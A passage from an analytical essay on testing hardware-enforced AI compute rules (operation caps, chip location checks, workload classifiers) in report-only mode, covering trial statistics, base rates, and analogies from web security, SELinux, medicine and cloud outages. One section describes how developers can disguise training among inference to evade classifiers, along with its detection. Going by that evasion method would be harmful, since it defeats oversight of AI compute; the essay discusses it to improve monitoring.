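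Planted tests are less useful with encrypted totals, though. If a batch contains 20 tests and the total is 22, there may have been two real would-be blocks, or seven real ones and five lost tests. A trial could use both individual sealed records, which are better for checking whether the log is complete, and encrypted totals, which are better for publishing results.

### Buyers who distrust the chip

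Privacy protections help little if the buyer thinks the chip does more than its maker admits. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with its chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that US AI experts had revealed that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted passage names no experts and includes no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the accusation. When it first announced its Fleet Intelligence software that December, Nvidia again said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors, and stressed that customers would install the software themselves.

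Nvidia can make that argument because its monitoring tool has no enforcement action. The maker of a chip with a report-only operation cap couldn't, because the cap is meant to halt jobs later. A foreign buyer might object to that later use even while the cap only reports. The reports are also a problem if they go to an American company that helps with US government audits.

The maker could leave the halting code out of the chip until the trial is over. It could also publish the source code and let buyers use attestation to check that their chips run it. Buyers should be able to see what leaves their data centre. Fleet Intelligence already lets customers write sample output to a local file and inspect it. On a chip with planted tests, the operator could get a readable copy of each record after the verifier has confirmed its arrival, when it is too late to remove the records of real would-be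 blocks.

Publishing a monitoring agent's code doesn't rule out a hidden function in the chip's circuits. Buyers could have an independent laboratory take apart a random sample of chips, though that is expensive and might miss a well-hidden function. If several countries share a rule, sending the logs to a body they control jointly, rather than to the manufacturer, would also help. Otherwise a country that distrusts the manufacturer may dismiss an accurate log or keep its chips out of the trial.

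## How long to observe, and how to read the would-be blocks

Even with complete and trustworthy logs, the operator has to decide how many days to collect. If the trial is too short, a rare error may first appear after the rule binds, but real violations go unblocked for as long as the trial runs. The right length depends mainly on how many wrongful stops the operator is willing to accept.

### How many chip-days a trial needs

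Suppose a training job runs on 16,384 accelerators, one blocked chip stalls all the others, and the operator can tolerate one wrongful stop in 30 days. In that time the job uses 16,384 × 30 = 491,520 chip-days, where a chip-day is one accelerator working for one day. The rule can therefore wrongly block a chip at most once in 491,520 chip-days, or about two times per million chip-days. For a single chip, that is one wrongful block in roughly 1,350 years.

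Watching many chips at once makes such a low rate measurable. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of p per chip-day, the probability of seeing none in n chip-days is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. An operator who sees no errors in n chip-days can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n (the "rule of three"). Here n has to be 3 × 491,520, or about 1.5 million chip-days, which a fleet of 100,000 accelerators completes in 15 days.

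For other cases, the number of days is

days = 3 × (chips in the job) × (days per tolerated stop) ÷ (chips in the trial)

If the job fills the whole fleet, the trial takes 90 days regardless of fleet size. The limit on false alarms also applies to all the rules on a chip combined. If five rules equally split an allowance of one false stop per 30 days, each may cause only 0.4 false alarms per million chip-days, and the trial on 100,000 chips takes 74 days instead of 15.

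A good rule will often fail a trial that allows no errors. If the rule's true error rate is a third of the limit, the operator should expect one error in the 15 days, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A longer trial can allow a few errors.

| Errors seen | Largest expected number consistent with that, at 95% confidence | Days needed on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 23 |
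| 2 | 6.3 | 31 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 38 |

The operator should choose a row before the trial starts, because moving down a row after each error gives a bad rule several chances to pass. If engineers change the rule on day 12, the earlier results came from different code, so the count starts again unless they can run the new version on saved inputs.

### Errors that come in groups

The 15-day figure is based on the assumption that each chip errs independently of the others, which is unlikely. Chips in one data centre share a network, a firmware version and often a customer, so whatever causes an error on one may cause it on many. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that numerical errors and corrupted data interrupted a training job on Meta's hardware 37 times, and that engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines. Treating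 them as 37 independent events would have overstated the evidence.

Suppose the fleet consists of groups of 1,000 chips, and that the correlation between errors on two chips in the same group is 0.1. For rare errors, this means that when one chip errs, each of the other 999 has about a 10% chance of erring too. Errors then arrive about a hundred at a time, and the gaps between them are about a hundred times longer. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

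1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9

where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation. The trial now needs 149 million chip-days, and the 15 days on 100,000 chips become about four years.

An operator needs the four years only to support the limit of 2 in a million for each chip. That limit matters if each wrongful stop does separate harm, for instance because enforcement disables the chip or each chip serves a different customer. It matters less for a large training job, because a hundred of its chips failing together stall the job only once. If each group works on a single job, the operator can count incidents per group, and 15 days are enough again. If the job uses chips from every group in the fleet, an incident in any group can stall it, and the trial takes 90 days.

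These shorter trials still depend on the groups being independent of one another. A bug in how the rule handles the end of a month would affect every chip on the same day, and a 15-day trial might miss that day however many chips it included. The trial has to last long enough to cover the events that could trigger this kind of error, such as a licence renewal, a firmware update or the start of a new training run.

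For the operation cap, observations should be counted in workloads rather than chip-days, because all the chips in a 16,384-chip workload get the same result, right or wrong. If 100,000 chips run the same 100 workloads throughout the trial, the operator has 100 observations, and seeing no errors shows only that the cap is wrong for fewer than 3% of such workloads. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 separate workloads with no errors.

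### Wrongful stops and ordinary breakdowns

One wrongful stop in 30 days is a strict limit compared with how often large training runs already fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, a figure cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is about one every three hours, or 233 in 30 days, so one wrongful stop in that time would have added 0.4% to the total. Meta still kept the job training more than 90% of the time by automating recovery, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

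Jobs on more recent hardware are interrupted somewhat less often. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, with eight GPUs to a server, a job on 16,384 GPUs would have about 140 interruptions in 30 days.

Larger jobs fail more often even if each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that if each link between a GPU and a network switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would still fail within half an hour. A rule that wrongly blocked each chip once in five years would interrupt the job about as often. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures from all causes at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting can take 10 of those minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training.

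Ten wrongful stops a month would add only 4% to the interruptions in a job like Llama 3's. If an operator accepted that many, the error limit would rise to 20 in a million, and an error-free trial would need only a day and a half on 100,000 chips. But wrongful stops can be harder to recover from than hardware faults. Automated recovery works by replacing a broken machine with a spare, and if a workload has been misclassified as over the cap, restarting it on different chips won't change the result. A wrong location result for a single chip is closer to a hardware fault, because the operator can swap the chip.

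The limit also depends on how a job handles failures. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs, and restart only the faulty replica while the others keep training. In their tests, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. On such a system, one blocked chip would not stall the whole job for long, so the operator could accept a higher error rate and run a shorter trial.

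### Sorting the would-be blocks

Someone has to decide which would-be blocks are errors before the errors can be counted. Would-be blocks have four main causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | A developer trains a model past the cap without permission | Investigate the developer |
| Bug that would cause a wrongful stop | The cap adds up the jobs of forty unrelated customers | Correct the code |
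| Lawful use that nobody listed | A climate simulation passes 10^26 operations, and the rule doesn't mention simulations | Ask the rule's owners whether they meant to cover it |
| Measurement fault | A congested network delays a location check | Measure again, or record "no verdict" |

Checking the inputs first is easiest. If the operation count or the ping was wrong, the analyst can stop there. Otherwise, the analyst works out the verdict by hand from the written rule. A different verdict suggests a bug in the code. If the verdicts match, the code applied the rule as written, and the remaining question is whether the rule's writers meant to stop this kind of work. An engineer can do the earlier checks, but the rule's owner has to answer that question.

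Finding the cause of each would-be block takes time. Salpekar and colleagues report that their engineers spent several hours to several days on each investigation of corrupted data. At four hours each, 500 would-be blocks would occupy one person for about a year. Some will remain unexplained, and the analysts should count these separately, because assigning them to whichever cause seems most likely can push a rule over or under its error limit.

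The best evidence on how messy such a log can get comes from web browsers. In *Why Is CSP Failing?*, Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson (2014) ran Content Security Policy in report-only mode on four of their own websites (two personal pages, an institution's site and a popular analysis service) and collected over 10 million reports. The policy forbade everything, so browsers reported every resource that a page loaded. They turned each distinct report into an entry on a list of permitted sources, then checked by hand whether the site really used that source.

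Most entries were wrong. For one personal page, the reports produced a list of 14 entries, of which three (21%) were correct. The list included several script sources, although the page contained no scripts. For the analysis service, 22 of 1,113 entries (2%) were correct. Many of the wrong entries came from visitors' browser extensions, such as ad blockers, price-comparison toolbars and a virus scanner, which add scripts and images to web pages. Some internet providers and anonymity services also altered pages on the way to the browser. The researchers could filter out entries whose address identified an extension, but this removed fewer than 5% of the wrong entries.

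The log from the analysis service looks much cleaner when counted by report instead of by entry. Only about 4% of the reports led to a wrong entry, but those reports accounted for 98% of the entries that somebody had to check. A log from accelerators could be as lopsided if every chip in a large job logs the same violation, while fifty different bugs produce one record each. Analysts should therefore group records by cause before calculating what share are errors.

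The number of reports about a script didn't show whether it belonged on the site either. The most common unwanted script, from a price-comparison tool, appeared in more than 22,000 reports, while the site's own progress meter appeared in only 9,000. If the researchers had allowed only the frequently reported scripts, they would have let in the price-comparison script and might have broken the meter. An attacker could also have changed the counts by sending forged reports.

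On the second personal page, all but two of the correct entries appeared within two days, and the last, an embedded video, took about two weeks. Wrong entries appeared at a fairly steady rate throughout, so each extra week gave the analysts more work but hardly any new information about the site.

Noise in the reports can end up in the enforced rule. Weissbacher and colleagues saw only one of the 10,000 most popular websites move from report-only mode to enforcement during their study. The site belonged to a Norwegian financial company, which collected reports for eight months. Its enforced policy permitted 74 sources, some of them for browser extensions, and allowed inline scripts. The researchers thought it gave little more protection than no policy.

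The percentages shouldn't be carried over to chips. Weissbacher and colleagues forbade everything to discover what to permit, whereas an operation cap blocks only one thing. Their data is also twelve years old, and ordinary web users install more odd software than data centres do. But schedulers, monitoring tools and resellers' software are likely counterparts to browser extensions. They sit between the customer and the chip, and any of them could change what the rule measures without the customer's knowledge.

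The study also supports testing by more than one method. The researchers sent an automated browser through their sites and compared its reports with those from visitors. On one site, the automated browser found resources that visitors' reports had missed because a technical mistake had kept the policy from reaching some pages. On another, it missed a resource that loaded only when someone submitted content. Accelerator operators have the same reason to run made-up test cases alongside customers' real workloads.

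### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose a location check detects 90% of diverted chips, meaning chips that someone has illegally moved, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The share of flags that are right depends on how many chips are diverted in the first place, which statisticians call the base rate:

share right = (0.9 × b) ÷ (0.9 × b + 0.005 × (1 − b))

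where b is the base rate. For 100,000 chips, this gives the following results.

| Diverted chips | Diverted chips flagged | Other chips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 200 (0.2%) | 180 | 499 | 27% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 500 | 15% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise told her that such estimates are very uncertain because they are based on the cases investigators have found, and that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. Suppose the known cases amounted to 0.1% of all chips. If 50% of smuggling were hidden, the base rate would be 0.2%, and 27% of the would-be blocks would be correct. If 90% were hidden,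 the base rate would be 1%, and the same check, with the same error rates, would be correct in 65% of its would-be blocks. In a fleet that owners join voluntarily, the share of smuggled chips could be even lower.

An operator can estimate the share of chips that are diverted from the log, but only if it knows the check's false-alarm rate. If the check flags 1,395 of 100,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% implies that 1% of the chips are diverted, while a rate of 1% implies only 0.4%. The operator can measure the false-alarm rate on chips that inspectors have just seen in the right place. If 600 such chips all pass independent checks, the rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

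A location check can work well as a reporting rule even if only 15% of its flags are correct, and still be far from ready to block anything. For an investigator, that rate would be excellent, since inspecting chips at random would find a diverted one only once in a thousand tries. Feldgoise describes the flags as leads for investigators. If each flag shut down the chip, 500 lawful owners' chips would stop for every 90 diverted ones. In a lawful job on 16,384 accelerators, a daily check would flag about 82 chips a day, more than 2,000 times the limit of one stop in 30 days.

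### How accurate location checks and classifiers are

The 90% and 0.5% are assumptions. The most thorough recent assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* rates each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and considers only physical inspections and ping-based checks good enough on all four. It also simulates more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never find more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Simulations like these show which method is more cost-effective under given assumptions, but a false-alarm rate has to be measured using real chips on real networks.

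CSET recommends gathering such experience before settling on a method. Companies would first use whichever location check they prefer, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could impose one after a testing period. CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Network congestion can make a chip fail a location check even though it hasn't moved. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server's ping within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to go both ways. If the nearest forbidden territory is 1,200 kilometres from the server, the chip passes. But if congestion adds 5 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometres away, and the check can no longer rule out the forbidden territory. A denser network of servers leaves more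 room for delay. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

A delay can only make a chip seem farther away, so a smuggler can't use one to make a distant chip seem close. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that companies should therefore report a chip if the area where it could be is too large. That would catch owners who deliberately delay replies, but also flag honest owners on congested networks. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, points out that congestion changes from moment to moment, so a fixed allowance will be wrong much of the time.

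The operator can reduce these errors by sending several pings and keeping the fastest reply. If congestion spoiled 5% of pings independently, it would spoil three in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. But *MCCL* cites measurements from training clusters in which slowdowns caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. If the route to a trusted server behaves similarly, three pings in one minute would be little more useful than one, and it would be better to spread them over a day.

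Base rates matter just as much for workload classifiers. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified work as training, it was right 97.4% of the time, and it found 98.9% of the training in their data. But more than half of their test runs were training. Suppose a company is allowed to use a fleet only for inference, but 1% of the work on it is training. With the classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, only about 25% of its flags would be right.

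The result also depends on how often the classifier runs. Rahman and Tajdari's main results are for 30 seconds of readings at a time, and a one-hour job contains 120 such periods. If each period had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, a rule that blocked a job after one flag would block about 98% of lawful one-hour jobs. In practice, the errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so false alarms would affect fewer jobs, but would affect those jobs repeatedly. A rule that required, say, 60 flagged periods in an hour would prevent most blocks caused by isolated errors, but a developer who trained for only 20 minutes in each hour would escape it.

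### Rules that miss their target

Each would-be block gives analysts a record to examine, but violations that the rule misses leave no such record. An empty log can therefore mean that the rule is written to detect the wrong thing.

The operation cap may already have this problem. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. A cap of 10^26 would have logged nothing for any of the models below it, even if every chip had counted perfectly.

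According to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the training that follows the main run. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10^26. The cap might therefore apply to the biggest models but not to slightly smaller ones that are nearly as capable.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has favoured 10^25, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, but a chip cannot determine either from an operation count.

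As with a classifier's threshold, the operator can test a lower cap on the same log if the log includes each workload's total operations. Suppose the six largest workloads in a trial reached 0.9, 1.4, 3, 6, 8 and 9.5 × 10^25 operations. A cap of 10^26 would have blocked none of them, a cap of 5 × 10^25 would have blocked three, and a cap of 10^25 would have blocked five. Analysts can then check whether those five are the models the rule's owners were worried about.

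A drawback of the lower cap is that it would block all forty customers' adaptations in the earlier example, even with the grouping bug fixed. The model they adapt took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, which already exceeds the cap of 10^25, although each adaptation adds only 6 × 10^23 operations. The owners of the rule would have to decide whether a small change to an existing model should count as a large training run.

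A long trial that logs no would-be blocks is also weaker evidence against wrongful stops than its length suggests. If a job uses 1% of the permitted operations, the cap can block it only if the count is wrong by a factor of 100. A trial might cover 1.5 million chip-days of such jobs and never test the cap on a difficult case. Counting only workloads, real or made up, that came within, say, a factor of three of the cap would be more informative.

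The longer the operator waits for more large workloads, the more outdated the threshold becomes. McCandlish says that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, not only more computing power. If the operations needed for a given capability halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of a four-year trial would take about 6 × 10^24 by the end. By the time the operator had enough data to trust a cap of 10^26, it would be sixteen times too high for its original purpose.

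A location rule can miss its target even when every ping is accurate, because it doesn't identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting chips through the cloud as a path of least resistance for organisations that can't legally import them. A location rule would return "allow" for each of those rented chips. That verdict is correct if the rule is meant to keep smuggled hardware out of a country, but the trial's good results would be misleading if the rule is meant to deny certain organisations computing power.

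Developers can also disguise forbidden work. In one method, a developer trains only a small add-on to a model and hides short bursts of that training among long stretches of inference. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested a classifier trained on other disguises but not this one, it detected between 48% and 88% of the disguised training. Adding a check for the brief dip in power that occurs when a program updates a model's weights raised detection to at least 98%. The disguise also slowed training by between 34% and 69% on the four models they timed. They measured a single GPU, so the figures for a large cluster could be quite different.

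To estimate how many violations a rule misses, the operator can compare the log with a separate list, such as training runs that developers have declared to a regulator. Suppose the log contains 18 runs over the cap, the declarations contain 20, and 14 runs appear in both. The rule caught 14 of the 20 declared runs, or 70%. If it catches undeclared runs at the same rate, the 18 runs in the log are 70% of the total, which is about 26. The two lists together contain 24 runs, so about two appear in neither. The true number is probably higher, because a developer who hides a run from the chip is unlikely to declare it.

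## What a report-only run cannot show

A separate list of training runs can reveal violations that a rule missed, but it cannot show what would have happened to the flagged jobs if the chips had halted them. In report-only mode those jobs keep running, so the operator learns only which jobs the rule would block and how they turn out without being blocked. The operator has to find out the effect of blocking them in some other way.

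### Why the cost of blocking has only bounds

For job i, let v_i be 1 if the verdict is "block" and 0 if it is "allow". Let r_i be the cost to everyone affected if the job runs on, and h_i the cost if the chips halt it. The extra cost of enforcement is

C = v_1 × (h_1 − r_1) + v_2 × (h_2 − r_2) + … + v_k × (h_k − r_k)

A report-only trial gives the operator every v_i and some idea of each r_i, but no h_i. Doubling the fleet or the observation period doubles the number of verdicts without revealing any h_i.

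The operator can at least estimate upper and lower limits for the cost of enforcement. Suppose a trial records 40 would-be blocks, all of lawful jobs, and each job takes 10,000 GPU-hours (1,000 accelerators for ten hours). If a halt destroys all of a job's work, enforcement would waste up to 400,000 GPU-hours. But large jobs regularly save checkpoints, copies of their state from which they can resume. If each job loses only the 200 GPU-hours since its last checkpoint (12 minutes on 1,000 accelerators), the total is 8,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the loss would be between $24,000 and $1.2 million.

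The chip could narrow this range by recording the time of the last checkpoint with each would-be block. Only a real halt would show whether the checkpoint loads properly and how soon the owner would be allowed to use it. That delay can matter more than the lost work, because the accelerators may stand idle while the owner appeals.

| What follows the halt | GPU-hours lost per job | GPU-hours lost for 40 jobs |
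|---|---|---|
| The job resumes at once from its last checkpoint | 200 | 8,000 |
| The work is lost, but other jobs use the accelerators at once | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| The job resumes from its checkpoint after the accelerators stand idle for a day | 24,200 | 968,000 |

The 400,000 figure is therefore an upper limit on lost work, not on the total cost. A company that misses a product launch because of a halted job could lose far more than its computing time.

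The benefit of enforcement is just as uncertain. If five of the would-be blocks had been real violations, the log would show that the developers exceeded the cap, but not whether a halt would have ended their projects or only moved them to chips without the rule.

The formula also relies on two assumptions that may not hold: that halting one job doesn't affect the others, and that the rule would return the same verdicts under enforcement.

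### The same limit in medicine

Hospitals often test medical AI in a "silent trial", in which the software makes predictions about real patients but doctors don't see the predictions. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that using such software is an intervention on the patient, like a treatment. The accuracy of the predictions can't show whether the intervention helps, because that is a question about cause and effect.

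Silent trials are still very good at finding faulty predictions. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. In development it had scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. But a score of 0.91 doesn't show that infants do better when doctors can see the predictions.

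*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar trial in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists couldn't see the AI's output, so there was no risk of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) or of the AI delaying anyone's care. The trial therefore couldn't measure how large either problem would be in normal use.

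Medical researchers therefore treat the silent trial as one stage of several. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on drugs for an irregular heartbeat, places it third of six. It is followed by small studies of how doctors use the predictions, including how often they override them, and then by a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing. Chip rules leave less room for human judgement in the decision itself, because the chip halts the job automatically. But people still decide how to respond to the halt, and a silent run can't show those decisions either.

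Joshi and colleagues also recommend off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate the results of a different way of deciding. The method depends on assumptions that may not hold, and it works best when the records contain similar cases that people handled differently. A report-only log contains no halted jobs. The nearest substitute is the record of ordinary hardware failures, which interrupt large training runs several times a day. An operator can measure how much work each failure destroyed and how long the restart took. These measurements give a fair estimate of h_i for a short interruption, but a poor one for a wrong verdict, which persists after the restart.

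### When a blocked program takes another path

A program whose request is refused may stop, try something else or continue without what it requested. Its response can change which rules it triggers later, so a report-only run's list of would-be blocks can be too long or too short.

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a part of many Linux systems that controls what each program may do, has a report-only setting called permissive mode. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* warns that the messages in this mode can differ from those under enforcement, and gives the example of a program that isn't allowed to read a directory. Under enforcement, SELinux logs one denial and the program stops. In permissive mode, the program goes on to read the files in the directory, and SELinux may log a denial for each of them. With 500 files, that could mean 501 denials instead of one. SELinux also logs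 only the first of a series of identical denials, so the number of entries doesn't show how many denials there were.

The same could happen with an operation cap. Suppose the faulty cap flags a customer's training job, the job finishes anyway, and the customer starts 25 more jobs that build on the new model. The log would contain 26 would-be blocks. If the cap had been enforced, the chips would have halted the first job, and the customer could not have started the other 25. Analysts should count this as one wrongful stop but include the 25 jobs when they estimate the losses it would have caused.

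The more worrying error is when a report-only run misses a block that would occur under enforcement. In April 2015, a software engineer asked the SELinux mailing list why his policy produced no denials in permissive mode but a new set when he enforced it (Spector, 2015, *Switching to enforcing mode introduces new policy issues?*). Stephen Smalley, an SELinux developer, replied that he had seen this before, and that an enforced denial can send the system or a program down a different path, which triggers further checks.

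Smalley doubted that it explained most of Spector's denials, though. Many concerned permission to search a directory, which a program always needs before it can open a file there, so permissive mode should have logged them too. He thought the logging system had probably lost some records. But Spector found no gaps in the sequence numbers, and removing a limit on the rate of messages changed nothing. The discussion ended without an answer, so Smalley's general remark is better evidence for the mechanism than the case that prompted it. Meanwhile, Spector had been adding permissions and restarting the machine, getting slightly further each time before the next denial.

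A log can also omit denials by design. Programs often ask for more access than they need, and SELinux policies can contain "dontaudit" rules that keep the resulting harmless denials out of the log. As Fedora's *Possible Causes of Silent Denials* explains, SELinux still blocks the access, so when a denial does cause a problem, the source is harder to find. Administrators can temporarily turn off the dontaudit rules to log every denial. An accelerator operator who hides known false alarms during a trial should at least keep counting them.

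On accelerators, a report-only run could miss a block that occurs only when two rules are both in force. Suppose one rule refuses a fast function, and the developer's program then falls back on a slower one that needs 30% more operations. In report-only mode, the program still gets the fast function and finishes at 8 × 10^25 operations, which is under the operation cap, so the log would show a would-be block for the function and none for the cap. With both rules in force, the same training would need 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and the cap would halt it shortly before the end.

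The trial can also change the conditions under which enforcement begins. Red Hat warns that programs may label files wrongly in SELinux's permissive mode. SELinux relies on these labels, so the errors cause problems after the switch to enforcement. A report-only cap similarly lets workloads exceed the limit before enforcement begins. If a model's training reaches 1.3 × 10^26 operations during the trial, the chips will block all further work on it from the first day of enforcement, including small adaptations by customers who had no part in the original training.

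The operator can look for such effects by enforcing the rule on a test cluster that runs copies of common jobs. As with Spector's restarts, each halt may hide the next problem, so the engineers have to fix the cause and rerun the job. The test cluster also covers only the programs that someone thought to copy. The operator can easily include its own software, but a customer's private training code, with fallbacks that only the customer knows about, is usually harder to include.

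### Retries and overcrowding

Cluster software normally restarts a failed job automatically, and a rule that halted the job will halt it again each time. A block that appears once in the report-only log can therefore happen dozens of times when the rule is enforced.

Restarts also use resources that other jobs need. Suppose the chips halt 40 jobs in the same minute, as they might on the first day of enforcement. Each job then reloads a 2-terabyte checkpoint from shared storage that can deliver 200 gigabytes per second. Loading all 80 terabytes takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds, after which the chips halt the jobs again and the cycle repeats. While the storage is busy, jobs that the rule allows have to wait to save their own checkpoints. None of this happens in report-only mode, because all 40 jobs keep running.

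This kind of crowding prolonged the worldwide failure of Google's request checks on 12 June 2025. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company's explanation that the restarting software created a "herd effect" and overloaded the systems it depended on. Google's first summary (Google, 2025) put the end of the incident at 13:49 Pacific time. All regions but one had recovered by 12:48, and the overloaded policy database delayed recovery in the remaining region.

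The usual defence is to make each program wait longer after every failed attempt and to add a random delay so that the programs don't all retry at the same time. Google's software lacked this defence. A job that waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 minutes makes five attempts in 31 minutes, whereas one that retries every minute makes 31.

Moving the work elsewhere can cause crowding too. In June 2026, a fire at a data centre in Delhi forced an emergency shutdown of networking equipment. Google rerouted the traffic, and demand then exceeded capacity in several Indian cities, so some customers had slower connections until late in the month, according to Google Cloud (2026). The incident did not involve governance rules, but a scheduler that sends halted jobs to another data centre would shift the load similarly.

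An operator can rehearse this by halting some of its own jobs and refusing to restart them for an hour. But small rehearsals can be misleading. In the storage example, five halted jobs would occupy the system for only 50 seconds, and probably nobody would notice. Trouble appears only when the halted jobs need more than the system can spare, and few operators will halt that much real work as an experiment. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, makes the general point that a system behaves differently while it recovers from a failure, and that this behaviour is very hard for engineers to test.

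### Enforcement code that has never run

A report-only trial runs none of the code that stops a job or releases it after an appeal. To halt a job on 20,000 accelerators, the guarantee processors have to set a common stopping point, give the job time to save its state, stop it, block it from restarting and send its owner the reason. If the owner wins an appeal, the processors have to release the job.

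Even a very reliable stop signal can fail at this scale. If each accelerator has a 99.99% chance of acting on the signal, the chance that all 20,000 do so is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%. On average, two would keep running, and they might wait forever for data from the others and remain unavailable to the next customer. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG devices to be able to enforce rules non-destructively, but a log of verdicts can't show whether a particular halt leaves the job and the hardware intact.

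Safety software can also stop ordinary work without reaching a wrong verdict. On 27 February 2026 Google changed the configuration of a filter that checks requests to its Gemini models. The change enabled code that handled certain requests badly, and the filter lost capacity. Google Cloud reported that customers got overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes on every Gemini model offered through its Vertex AI service. The errors occurred because the filter had too little capacity left to check the requests, not because it had judged them harmful. Engineers who examined only the filter's verdicts could have found them all correct and missed the fault.

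Switching on enforcement gradually helps only if the first group contains something to block. Google said that a feature flag, which lets engineers enable new checks step by step, would have caught its June 2025 bug in testing. Hochstein asks how the company knows this, since the code had run in every region for two weeks without triggering the bug.

The same can happen with a chip rule. Suppose a fleet runs 2,000 jobs during the trial and the rule would block 40 of them, or 2%. If the operator first enforces the rule on 20 random jobs, there is a 67% chance (0.98^20) that it blocks none of them. The operator might then conclude that enforcement works, although the chips haven't halted a job yet.

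Planting jobs is a better way to solve this problem than waiting. The operator can reuse the dummy workloads that test the log, adding a signed instruction that enforces the rule on them alone, so that the chips have to halt them. It can then check whether all the chips stopped, whether the checkpoint loads and whether neighbouring jobs were disrupted. The operator should also test the release, because if the cap halts jobs correctly but can't release them, every mistaken halt would cause a long outage.

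But halting a dummy job on eight accelerators is a weak test of halting a job on 20,000, and a dummy job that large uses 20,000 GPU-hours for each hour it runs. The operator also has to plant a different dummy job for each kind of rule. Cloudflare's engineers had used their kill switch several times and followed the standard procedure, but it failed in December 2025 when they first used it on a particular type of rule.

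Testing with planted violations is hardest when enforcement is irreversible. Each full test of a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator uses up a chip. To show with 95% confidence that the response works at least 95% of the time, a manufacturer would have to test it on about 60 chips and have it work on every one.

### Rare conditions and grace periods

Some faults appear only after an event that may not occur during the trial. If an event happens at random once a year on average, a 60-day trial has about an 85% chance of missing it. Adding more chips to the trial doesn't reduce that chance when the event affects the whole fleet at once. Faults in rules with a grace period are even easier to miss, because the damage can come after the trial ends even if the trigger occurs during it.

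Google's outage of 14 December 2020 began this way. The company's User ID Service keeps a unique identifier for every account and handles the credentials with which people log in. Google was moving the service to a new system for managing quotas, the limits on how much of a resource each service may use. In October it registered the service with the new system but left parts of the old one in place, and these wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes the company's report on what followed:

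1. A grace period on enforcing quotas delayed any effect for at least six weeks.
2. When the grace period ended, the automated system cut the service's quota to match its supposed lack of use.
3. The account database could no longer record changes, and its data soon became outdated.
4. The service rejects outdated data for security reasons, so it stopped confirming who people were.

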